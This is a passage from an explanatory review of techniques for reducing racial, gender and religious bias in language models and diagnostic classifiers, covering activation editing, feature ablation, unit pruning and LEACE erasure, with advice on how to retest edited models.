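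Completely removing the 500 dimensions worked even better in admissions, reducing bias by 81%. But in hiring it made the model reject everyone. The bias score was then zero, because it measures only how much decisions differ between equally qualified applicants of different races.

Nguyen and Tan next tested the dimensions they had found in admissions in other settings. Averaging still worked on hiring decisions, cutting the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. It failed when they presented the same admissions details as a bulleted list, because the acceptance rate fell from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated each applicant's race, averaging reduced the bias score from 22.32 to 4.83. However, averaging the layer's entire activations gave almost the same score (5.05), so the reduction is only weak evidence that the race dimensions in particular were responsible.

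The directions that Karvonen and Marks used transferred much better than Nguyen and Tan's, in their case from artificial scenarios to real résumés. Karvonen and Marks edited one direction per attribute at every layer and every word, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of dimensions at one layer, on the last word only. Karvonen and Marks also used models about five to ten times larger. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so a developer can't assume that an edit will still work after even a change in the prompt's format.

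### Removing a stereotype but keeping the knowledge

A language model may need some demographic information, such as the fact that "Diego" is usually a man's name, but it should not treat an engineer as a man by default. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether an edit to Gemma-2 9B can remove such stereotypes and keep the useful information. They turned off sparse autoencoder features and measured how well the model still matched names to race and gender, and how unevenly it matched professions to these groups.

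The features to turn off were chosen in two ways. Attribution estimates how much turning off a feature would change the answer, while correlation picks features that are active when a particular group appears. Turning off the attribution features for gendered names reduced gender stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved the recognition of names. The same approach for race reduced stereotyping by 34.2% but also reduced recognition by 2.1%.

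Racial stereotyping fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters, differences that the overall race result does not show. The measure counts a profession as unbiased if the model assigns it equally to all four racial groups. This is a reasonable test for stereotypes, but it does not reflect the actual makeup of the workforce.

Shan and Mueller also compared the model's guesses about the education of people in each profession with US labour statistics. Editing features chosen by attribution increased the mismatch by 75.5%, and the edited model defaulted to a bachelor's degree even for jobs that normally need a different level of education. Editing those chosen by correlation reduced the mismatch by 30.7%. The best way to choose features therefore depended on the attribute, and a developer would have to find it by testing.

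### Pruning units that respond to demographic words

In *Fairness Pruning*, Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026) tried a method that takes less computation and needs no autoencoder. They gave small language models pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "Christian" and "Muslim", and found the units whose activations changed most. They set the weights of up to 40 of these units to zero. The Llama 3.2 1B model kept 99.5% of its performance on general tests, which is unsurprising because 40 units are 0.03% of the total in the layers they pruned.

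The effect on bias was erratic on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. Some questions give too little information to answer, while others give enough.

| Model and units removed | Religious bias, too little information | Religious bias, answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, none | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 5 units | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 40 units | 6.67% | 6.62% |
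| Llama 3.2 3B, none | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 20 units | 1.50% | −1.67% |

A negative number means the model leaned against the stereotype. Martra and colleagues attribute the reversals to how they chose the units. Their score measures the size of a unit's response but not its direction, so the selected units can include some that strengthen a stereotype and others that suppress it. Suppose one unit adds 3 to a stereotyped answer and another subtracts 2. Removing both lowers the total from 1 to 0, but removing only the second raises it to 3.

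Switching off the same five units could improve one story and worsen another. In a story about a police officer approaching a Black man, the officer originally threatened to shoot him, but with the units off, the officer demanded to search him instead. In a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood, however, switching off the units made the neighbours start to hate the family. The units clearly affect how the model handles demographic words, but switching them off is not a reliable fix.

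### When a model should keep the information

Erasing an attribute also removes useful information when the attribute is associated with what the model should predict. He et al. examined this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The model had to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. A tube isn't a demographic attribute, but the mathematics would be the same for a disease that is more common in one sex.

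Suppose a diagnostic score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, with or without a tube. The average is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE makes these two averages equal. If it does so by lowering every score in the tube group by 0.77, collapsed lungs with a tube average 0.23, which is much closer to the 0 for images with neither a tube nor a collapsed lung than to the 1 for collapsed lungs without a tube.

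In the experiment, LEACE reduced the AUC of a linear diagnostic classifier from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. A small neural network's AUC fell much less, from 0.918 to 0.897. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker could still detect a tube with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before the edit.

He and colleagues propose equalising the averages separately among images with and without the disease. This version kept the linear classifier's AUC at 0.865 and hid the tubes about as well as LEACE (0.767). They also prove that if the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, an edit that preserves any linear signal for the diagnosis cannot equalise the averages both overall and within each diagnosis.

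In medical diagnosis, it is usually more sensible to equalise a model's average scores between groups within each diagnosis than across all patients. If a disease is more common in women, a model that gives both sexes the same average score must distort some patients' results. There is less reason to keep demographic information that doesn't improve diagnosis, and removing the linear signal for race hardly changed diagnostic accuracy in the chest X-ray models that Kim and colleagues studied. The case for removing race's influence on decisions is much stronger in hiring, because race is not a qualification.

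Equalising within each diagnosis also preserves any bias in the recorded diagnoses, for example if doctors have missed a disease more often in one group. An employer who used past hiring decisions as labels would have the same problem.

### Retesting an edited model

An auditor retesting the model should repeat the matched pairs with the prompts that the employer or hospital will use, and report each version separately. The pairs should include indirect clues such as colleges, since a model can respond to race without seeing a name. The number of pairs also matters. If the decision changes in 9% of pairs, as in the earlier example, 222 pairs give a margin of error of about 4 points, so a test that finds no significant gap could still have missed one of 3 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take roughly 3,500 pairs.

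Matched pairs can't show whether the decisions are good, because a model that rejects everyone treats both members of every pair the same. The tester should therefore compare overall acceptance rates before and after the edit, along with each group's error rates if the true outcomes are available. The tester should also run a control that removes the same number of random directions, as with other interventions on activations.

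If the aim is to hide the attribute, it is not enough for a linear probe to perform at chance. LEACE mathematically guarantees that result on the data used to fit it, however much information remains. He and colleagues recommend attacks with non-linear classifiers on new data, run separately for people with and without the condition. Combining the two groups can mislead, because an attacker who knows only the diagnosis can already guess fairly well who had a tube.

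The developer should repeat these tests whenever the model or the prompt changes.
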